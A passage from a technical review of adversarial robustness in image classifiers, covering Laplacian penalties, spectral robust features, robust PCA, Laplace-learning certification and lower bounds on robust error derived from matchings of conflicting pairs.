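| Ambient regularization | 0.31 | 0.0065 | 0.00734 | 66 |
| Manifold regularization | 0.38 | 0.0045 | 0.00625 | 77 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.25 | 0.0032 | 0.00237 | 94 |

Adaptive weights gave the best result in every column. In the navigation task, the largest weights were near the corners of obstacles, where the robot has to turn sharply. But the robot test sets contained only 25 and 24 trajectories, and none of these experiments involved an attack.

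Adaptive weights also tolerated more errors in the graph than manifold regularization did. In a test with two crescent-shaped classes, each with one labelled sample and 200 unlabelled samples, manifold regularization classified every sample correctly only when no edge joined the two crescents. Adaptive weights did so even with 217 such edges, but not with 251. This tolerance matters for images because kNN graphs of pixel data join many pairs from different classes.

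Even a valid bound along the manifold would leave out the directions off it, where an attacker is free to move.

### Perturbed copies of each image

Jin and Rinard address those directions by changing the graph. They point out that 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are far too sparse for edges between them to describe how a network behaves within 8/255 of any one image, so they use perturbed copies of each image as the nodes.

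Edges between copies of the same image are short and edges between different images are long, and a Gaussian weight falls very quickly with distance. If a short edge has weight 0.37, an edge three times as long has weight 0.37⁹, or about 0.0001. Jin and Rinard drop the long edges, so the graph breaks into one small piece per image. What remains of the Laplacian penalty is

Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ + r) − f(xᵢ − r)‖²,

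where every entry of r is randomly +ε or −ε. This solves the mismatch between attack radii and distances among natural images, but the graph no longer relates one image to another.

The penalty still measures an average over random directions. If the network has a single output and is linear near x with gradient a, a random r changes the output by about ε‖a‖₂, while the worst r changes it by ε‖a‖₁. For a CIFAR-10 image, the worst change is up to √3,072 (about 55) times as large as the random one.

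The network may not be linear over that distance either. A ReLU network is linear on any region where the same neurons are active, so Jin and Rinard add another term that penalizes differences between the activation patterns at xᵢ + r and xᵢ − r. They replace the on-off patterns with a smooth approximation so that the term has useful gradients. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with and without each term, along with the accuracy they cite for ordinary PGD training.

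| Training | Clean images | PGD, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Both terms | 69.95% | 40.54% |
| Output term only | 34.74% | 20.11% |
| Activation term only | 90.24% | 24.87% |

Using both terms gives much higher accuracy under attack than using either alone. Training took three hours on one GPU, compared with about 80 hours for standard PGD training. But accuracy fell to 36.90% under a stronger version of AutoAttack, about ten points below the 46.95% that Kanai and colleagues measured under AutoAttack for the same architecture with standard PGD training. The Laplacian penalty takes less computation than PGD training but gives considerably lower clean accuracy and robustness.

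Jin and Rinard prove that, as the number of images grows, the graph of perturbed copies and the original graph lead to the same operator. That operator is the manifold's Laplace operator only if the width of the Gaussian shrinks to zero, and ε with it, so the theorem does not apply to a network trained at a fixed radius of 8/255. The penalty itself provides no bound at that radius.

Jin and Rinard obtained a guarantee by a different method, using an exact solver to check a small network trained with both terms. The solver proved that the network classified 21.04% of test images correctly under every perturbation within 8/255. The network's clean accuracy was 36.66%. They call the 21.04% state of the art. It is slightly above the 20.27% of an earlier network checked the same way, but their table also lists four networks with higher certified accuracy, between 21.78% and 35.2%, two of them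 at a slightly smaller radius.

### Pair penalties and weight penalties in 2026

More recent work often penalizes steep slopes directly. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) trains an embedding φ with an extra loss on pairs of nearby inputs x and z that violate

‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖² ≤ K²‖x − z‖².

This penalty is zero for pairs within the limit, so, like a constraint, it acts only where the network is too steep. If φ satisfied the limit everywhere and the classifier on top tolerated embedding changes of size r, the whole system would tolerate input changes of size r/K. But a training loss of zero guarantees the limit only for the pairs used in training, so it does not guarantee this tolerance.

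A penalty on the weights can limit a network's sensitivity at every input. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) penalizes a variant of the product of the layers' spectral norms, and proves that the trained network's expected Lipschitz constant stays bounded as the sample grows. In simulations, the penalized networks were less sensitive to small input changes than unpenalized ones and had similar accuracy. Cerviño and colleagues object that such methods impose smoothness on inputs that never occur in the data. That restriction may be unnecessary for physical systems, but adversarial examples are often such inputs.

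## Laplacian eigenvectors as robust features, and limits set by the dataset

A Laplacian penalty pushes a network towards outputs that change little between neighbouring samples. Garg and colleagues instead compute the smoothest possible outputs as an eigenvector of the data graph's Laplacian. They use this eigenvector as a robust feature, a number for each input that barely changes under a small perturbation but still varies across the dataset. The construction involves no network, so it also leads to a limit on how robust any function on the dataset can be.

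### The second eigenvector

The graph joins every two samples whose distance is at most a threshold T, measured in the norm that limits the attacker. The feature of sample i is the entry vᵢ of v, the unit eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian with the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂. Among all unit vectors whose entries sum to zero, v has the smallest sum of squared differences across edges. Without the unit-length and zero-sum conditions, the best choice would be a constant function, which is perfectly robust but cannot distinguish between samples.

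If an attacker moves every sample by at most ε, the distance between two samples changes by at most 2ε. An edge can therefore appear or disappear only if that distance was within 2ε of T. Let G⁻ be the graph with threshold T − 2ε and G⁺ the graph with threshold T + 2ε, and mark their eigenvalues with the same signs. If u is the second eigenvector after the attack, then

‖u − v‖ ≤ 2√2 · √[(λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻)],

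after changing the sign of u if necessary, since −u is an equally valid eigenvector.

The proof compares the attacked graph with G⁻. The attacked graph contains every edge of G⁻ and no edge outside G⁺, and each extra edge adds a nonnegative term to the quadratic form. With L⁻ for the Laplacian of G⁻,

u′L⁻u ≤ λ₂ of the attacked graph ≤ λ₂⁺.

Now write u = αw + βz, where w is the second eigenvector of G⁻ and z is a unit vector perpendicular to both w and the constant vector. Then

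u′L⁻u ≥ α²λ₂⁻ + β²λ₃⁻.

Since α² + β² = 1, these inequalities give β² ≤ (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻)/(λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻). The vector u is within √2·|β| of w or −w. The same bound holds for v, because leaving the data unchanged is also a permitted attack, so u and v are at most twice that distance apart.

Two unit vectors are at most √2 apart if the sign of one is chosen to bring them closer, so the bound is informative only when the ratio under the root is below 1/4.

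Suppose the data form two clusters, each at most 4ε wide and at least 10ε apart. With T = 6ε, the thresholds of G⁻ and G⁺ are 4ε and 8ε. Both graphs join every pair inside a cluster and no pair across clusters, so they are identical and λ₂⁺ = λ₂⁻ = 0. The gap λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻ equals the number of points in the smaller cluster. The bound is zero, so no attack within ε changes the feature. With 50 samples in each cluster, the feature is 0.1 throughout one cluster and −0.1 in the other.

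A small increase in ε can remove the guarantee entirely. Suppose four samples lie in a row, 1 apart, and T = 1.5. With ε = 0.2, the thresholds 1.1 and 1.9 both give the path 1-2-3-4, and the feature stays at 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65. With ε = 0.3, the lower threshold is 0.9, so G⁻ has no edges, λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻ is zero and the bound is infinite. In a large set of images, some pairs will almost always lie close to the threshold, and the bound then depends on how much those pairs affect the eigenvalues.

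### Several eigenvectors and new inputs

A single eigenvector can't separate ten digits, so Garg and colleagues also use k eigenvectors, starting from the second. When two eigenvalues are close, a small perturbation can mix their eigenvectors, and the features then change even though the vectors span nearly the same space. The bound allows for this with an invertible matrix M. If F(xᵢ) holds the k features of sample i and F̃(xᵢ) holds them after the attack, some M satisfies

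√(Σᵢ ‖M F(xᵢ) − F̃(xᵢ)‖²) ≤ 2√(2k) · √[(λₖ₊₁⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λₖ₊₂⁻ − λ₂⁻)].

For ten clean clusters and k = 9, the right side of the bound is again zero. The bound is weaker than it appears for a fixed classifier, because M can depend on the attack but a classifier trained beforehand cannot.

To get the feature of a new input x, add x to the n training samples as an extra node, recompute the second eigenvector and read off the entry for x. Of the two possible signs, take the one that agrees better with the eigenvector of the training set. Only x moves in this case, so its edges have thresholds T ± ε and all other edges stay fixed. Under suitable conditions, with 95% probability over the training set, the feature changes by less than

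6√2 · √[(λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻)]

for at least 95% of new inputs.

This guarantee is hard to use. The feature is one entry of a unit vector with n + 1 entries, so its typical size for 10,000 samples is 0.01. For the bound to fall below 0.01, the ratio under the root must be less than 1 in 720,000. The theorem also requires a large gap between λ₂ and λ₃ on typical training sets, with an average of at least about 200,000 under the constants in the published proof. No eigenvalue of an unweighted Laplacian exceeds the number of nodes, so the training set needs at least about that many samples, although a more careful proof could probably lower the figure.

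### A limit for every function on the dataset

The converse result starts from any function F* that is robust on the dataset, however someone found it. Its values on the samples again have length 1 and sum to zero, and moving every sample by up to ε changes the vector of values by at most δ. Write G(t) for the graph with threshold t, and let d be the largest degree in G(ε). The spectral feature from G(2ε/3) then changes by at most

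δ · √[8(d + 1) / (λ₃ − λ₂)]

when every sample moves by up to ε/6, with both eigenvalues taken from G(ε/3). As the authors' slides put it, the spectral approach finds a robust feature if one exists, under certain conditions on the Laplacian.

The proof turns the edges of G(ε) into attacks. A matching is a set of edges that share no nodes. Since matched samples are at most ε apart, an attacker can swap every matched pair at once. F* is robust, so its squared differences across the matching add up to at most δ². Vizing's theorem divides all the edges of G(ε) into at most d + 1 matchings, so the squared differences over the whole graph add up to at most (d + 1)δ². The Rayleigh quotient then gives

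λ₂ of G(ε) ≤ (d + 1)δ².

Putting this into the upper bound, with thresholds ε/3 and ε, completes the proof.

The intermediate inequality limits every model and does not involve the gap. Rearranged, it gives δ ≥ √(λ₂/(d + 1)). A classifier that divides the dataset into equal halves can be represented by assigning 1/√n to the samples in one half and −1/√n to those in the other. Each changed prediction then adds 4/n to the squared change, so an attacker can change the predictions on at least a share λ₂/(4(d + 1)) of the samples. If λ₂ is high relative to the degree, the samples are too well connected at distance ε for any balanced division to be robust.

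The full converse is informative when the degree is low and the spectral gap is large, but these conditions conflict because, in a large graph, λ₃ is at most about the average degree. The factor multiplying δ therefore can't fall much below √8, or about 2.8. It comes close to that value only if samples have about as many neighbours within ε as within ε/3, as in tight clusters. If the samples fill a ten-dimensional region evenly, each has about 3¹⁰, or 59,000, times as many neighbours within ε as within ε/3, and the factor is at least about 690.

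Garg and colleagues call the bound mainly theoretical because meaningful structure at the scale of an attack would often require an extremely large dataset. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, the nearest neighbour of a typical CIFAR-10 image is about 15 attack radii away. Nearly every node of G(ε) is therefore isolated, so λ₂ is zero and the limit excludes nothing. If the images lie on a ten-dimensional manifold, bringing neighbours 15 times closer takes about 15¹⁰ (nearly 600 billion) times as many images. One referee of Garg and colleagues' paper called the bounds "very loose", and another noted that some are vacuous on problems of realistic size.

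### Two concentric spheres

The method works almost perfectly on a dataset that Justin Gilmer and coauthors designed to be hard for neural networks. The two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and R > 1 in a high-dimensional space. Garg and colleagues take N random training points from each sphere and set ε = (R − 1)/8 and T = √2 + 2ε.

In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras, two points on the inner sphere are therefore about √2 apart, and points on different spheres are about √(1 + R²) apart. With R = 1.3, the typical distances are 1.41 within the inner sphere, 1.64 between the spheres and 1.84 within the outer sphere. The graph joins points closer than the threshold of 1.49, so it connects all the inner points to each other and leaves every outer point isolated.

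A new point from the inner sphere connects to all the inner training points, and one from the outer sphere connects to nothing. Moving the new point by ε does not change these connections, except for a share of points that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. The training graph has N + 1 separate pieces and therefore N + 1 eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, which Garg and colleagues use. One combination of these eigenvectors is 1 on the inner training points and 0 on the outer ones. Projecting it onto the corresponding eigenvectors of the enlarged graph gives a new inner point the value N/(N + 1) and a new outer point the value 0, so a linear classifier can separate them.

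Nearest-neighbour classification fails on the outer sphere because a point there is usually closer to inner points than to other outer points. The eigenvectors may not be necessary to avoid this, since counting the training points within distance T would classify the spheres equally well. The exact structure also requires very high dimensions. With R = 1.3 and 1,000 points on each sphere, it takes around 9,000 dimensions to make random variation in the distances small enough for all the inner pairs to satisfy the proof's conditions.

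### MNIST and 45 pairs of digits

For a more realistic test, Garg and colleagues built a graph of 11,000 MNIST images, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and used 20 eigenvectors as features for a linear classifier. One version of the graph joined images within a Euclidean distance of 9, and the other joined every pair with weight exp(−0.1‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²). Node degrees varied widely, so they used a Laplacian rescaled by the degrees, although their theorems concern the unscaled one. They compared both versions with a network that had one hidden layer of 200 units and was adversarially trained with PGD.

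The weighted version was more accurate than the network under large perturbations, and it also outperformed the unweighted version. Garg and colleagues suggest that weights preserve more information about distance. Locality could also matter, because the weighted graph gives a pair at distance 5 about 270 times the weight of a pair at distance 9, while the unweighted graph weights them equally.

The comparison with the network is not a fair test of robustness, because Garg and colleagues made the adversarial images by attacking the network and then reused them on the spectral classifiers. The spectral classifiers were therefore tested only against a transferred attack, which is usually weaker than the white-box attack used on the network. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower their results and that deep convolutional networks might do better.

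They chose transferred attacks because differentiating through the distances and the eigenvector computation is very expensive. An attacker could probably avoid most of that cost. For an unscaled Laplacian, the eigenvector equation at a new node 0 of degree d₀ is

v₀ = (Σⱼ w₀ⱼvⱼ) / (d₀ − λ₂).

The new input's feature is thus close to a weighted average of its neighbours' features. Adding one node to a large graph hardly changes the eigenvector's other entries, so an attacker could hold them fixed and follow the gradient of this average, computing 10,000 distances per step. PGD with this approximation would be a natural adaptive attack (one designed for the particular defence). The same formula would also reduce the computation needed to classify new inputs, although the robustness theorem covers only the exact eigenvector.

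Another reviewer of the paper by Garg and colleagues asked whether robust features always produce a robust model. They do if the classifier on top has a small Lipschitz constant. But a network trained on features that differ by only a few hundredths may need a large constant, which could cancel the benefit.

In a separate experiment, Garg and colleagues tested whether a dataset's spectrum predicts how robust a network can become. They made 45 datasets of 5,000 images, one for each pair of MNIST digits, and trained a small network on each with PGD. They attacked test images at a Euclidean radius of 1 and compared the error with the spectral upper bound. For each pair, they set the lower threshold to the smallest value that left no image isolated, and the upper threshold 2 higher.

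The correlation was 0.52 after they removed one outlier, so the bound accounts for about 27% of the variation in error. They describe the correlation as not too strong, and a referee found the plot "not very convincing". The 45 results are not fully independent because each digit appears in nine pairs. A single unusual image can set both thresholds for its dataset. The trend could also be explained by how similar the two digits are. Comparing the spectral bound with the average distance between the classes would show whether the eigenvalues add any information about the error.

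### Robustness guarantees with other features and classifiers

Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, criticize the spectral feature for its dependence on the eigenvalue gap and for the need to recompute the Laplacian with every new point. Their alternative is a robust form of principal component analysis. It projects inputs onto a subspace with projection matrix Π, chosen to keep most of the data's variation while limiting

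κ = max over ‖z‖∞ ≤ 1 of ‖Πz‖₂.

An attack that changes each coordinate by up to ε then moves the projected input by at most κε, for any input. Projecting a new input takes only one matrix multiplication. For one colour channel of CIFAR-10, transformed into 1,024 frequency coefficients, a 200-dimensional subspace kept more than 99% of the signal with κ between 19 and 21. Without the projection, κ would be 32. The guarantee is firmer than the spectral one, but the projection reduces sensitivity by only about 34% to 41%, and the guarantee applies to changes in the coefficients.

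A graph can also give a guarantee for a complete classifier. In *Robust Certification for Laplace Learning on Geometric Graphs*, Thorpe and Wang (2021) study a method that fixes the values of labelled samples and chooses the rest to minimize v′Lv. They prove that, even if an attacker moves every sample, the values away from the edge of the data region stay close to the true label function with high probability. The guarantee covers perturbations up to a constant times h√β, where h is the distance within which the graph joins samples and β is the share of samples with labels.

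Thorpe and Wang's classifier needs about (log N)/β neighbours per sample, compared with √(N log N) in the corresponding guarantee for nearest-neighbour voting. For 60,000 samples with 10% labelled, that is 110 against 812, ignoring constants. But their guarantee limits the radius by h, which shrinks as the graph becomes finer, and the nearest-neighbour guarantee has no comparable limit. They also assume that the true label function has a finite Lipschitz constant, so some of the robustness comes from that assumption.

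### Exact limits from conflicting pairs

The matchings in Garg and colleagues' proof do not use labels. Adding labels makes it possible to calculate the lowest error any classifier could achieve on a dataset under attack. Two images from different classes conflict if they are at most 2ε apart. An attacker can then perturb both into the same image, so every classifier gets at least one of them wrong.

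Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, join all such pairs in a two-class dataset and find the largest matching. With N images in each class and m matched pairs, the lowest possible error is

m / (2N).

Each of the m matched pairs forces at least one error, and the pairs share no images, so any classifier makes at least m errors among the 2N images. A classical theorem on two-class graphs shows that some classifier makes exactly m errors. In the four-sample square with sides of length 1, let samples 1 and 2 form one class and samples 3 and 4 the other. Below a Euclidean radius of 0.5, no pair conflicts and the minimum error is zero. At 0.5, the pairs 1-4 and 2-3 conflict, and every classifier has an error of at least 50%.

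Bhagoji and colleagues applied the calculation to 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Networks trained with PGD had higher errors than the limit, and the gap grew with the attack radius, most on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging above a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet forcing random guessing takes a much larger radius on CIFAR-10 than on the other two, so its classes are better separated even though they are harder for networks to classify.

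Other researchers have extended these limits:

- Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derives explicit bounds from the geometry of the two classes and also uses matching to compute the best attack.
- *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) covers more than two classes. Adding conflicts among three or more images at once hardly changed the limits, so pairs contain most of the information.
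- García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, replace the error rate with cross-entropy and other losses. For a finite dataset, the calculation becomes a convex optimization problem, and leaving out conflicts among many classes still gives a valid limit.

Matching is more useful than the spectral converse for judging a classifier, because it uses the labels and has no unknown slack on the sample. At common attack radii, however, it also rules out very little. Yang and colleagues found that no two CIFAR-10 training images conflict at a p = ∞ radius of 8/255, so the lower bound on error is zero and the low robust accuracy of real networks must have another cause.

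Too little training data may be one reason robust networks are hard to train. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of 77 papers, describes a result by Ludwig Schmidt and coauthors for linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes. The number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy is constant without attacks but grows as the square root of the input dimension under attack. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the square root is about 55. Other work in the survey finds that linear classifiers do not need the extra samples when the classes are far apart compared with the attack radius. CIFAR-10 meets that condition, so the linear theory does not fully explain why robust deep networks are hard to train.

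Limits for a finite set of images may also overstate the robustness achievable on the population they come from, since unseen images can be closer together. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives a condition on the distribution itself. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be concentrated, which roughly means that most of its probability lies in a region of very small volume.

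This work leaves largely untested whether the Laplacian's eigenvalues predict attainable robustness beyond MNIST. The survey groups its papers under eight properties of data, which include separation, density and dimension but not graph spectra. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) has a broader design than the study of 45 digit pairs. It compares datasets of natural and medical images, plotting the increase in loss under single-step attacks against label sharpness, a measure of how abruptly labels change between similar images. The same datasets would suit a test of the spectral bound.

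Measurements on trained networks show a clearer pattern. Salvatore and colleagues found that, among CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the region a network confidently assigns to a class has fewer dimensions when the network is more robust. Even for the most robust networks, that region had about 250 dimensions by the variance-based measure, far more than natural images have. But this measurement requires a trained network, so it can't be used to set a limit from the data alone.
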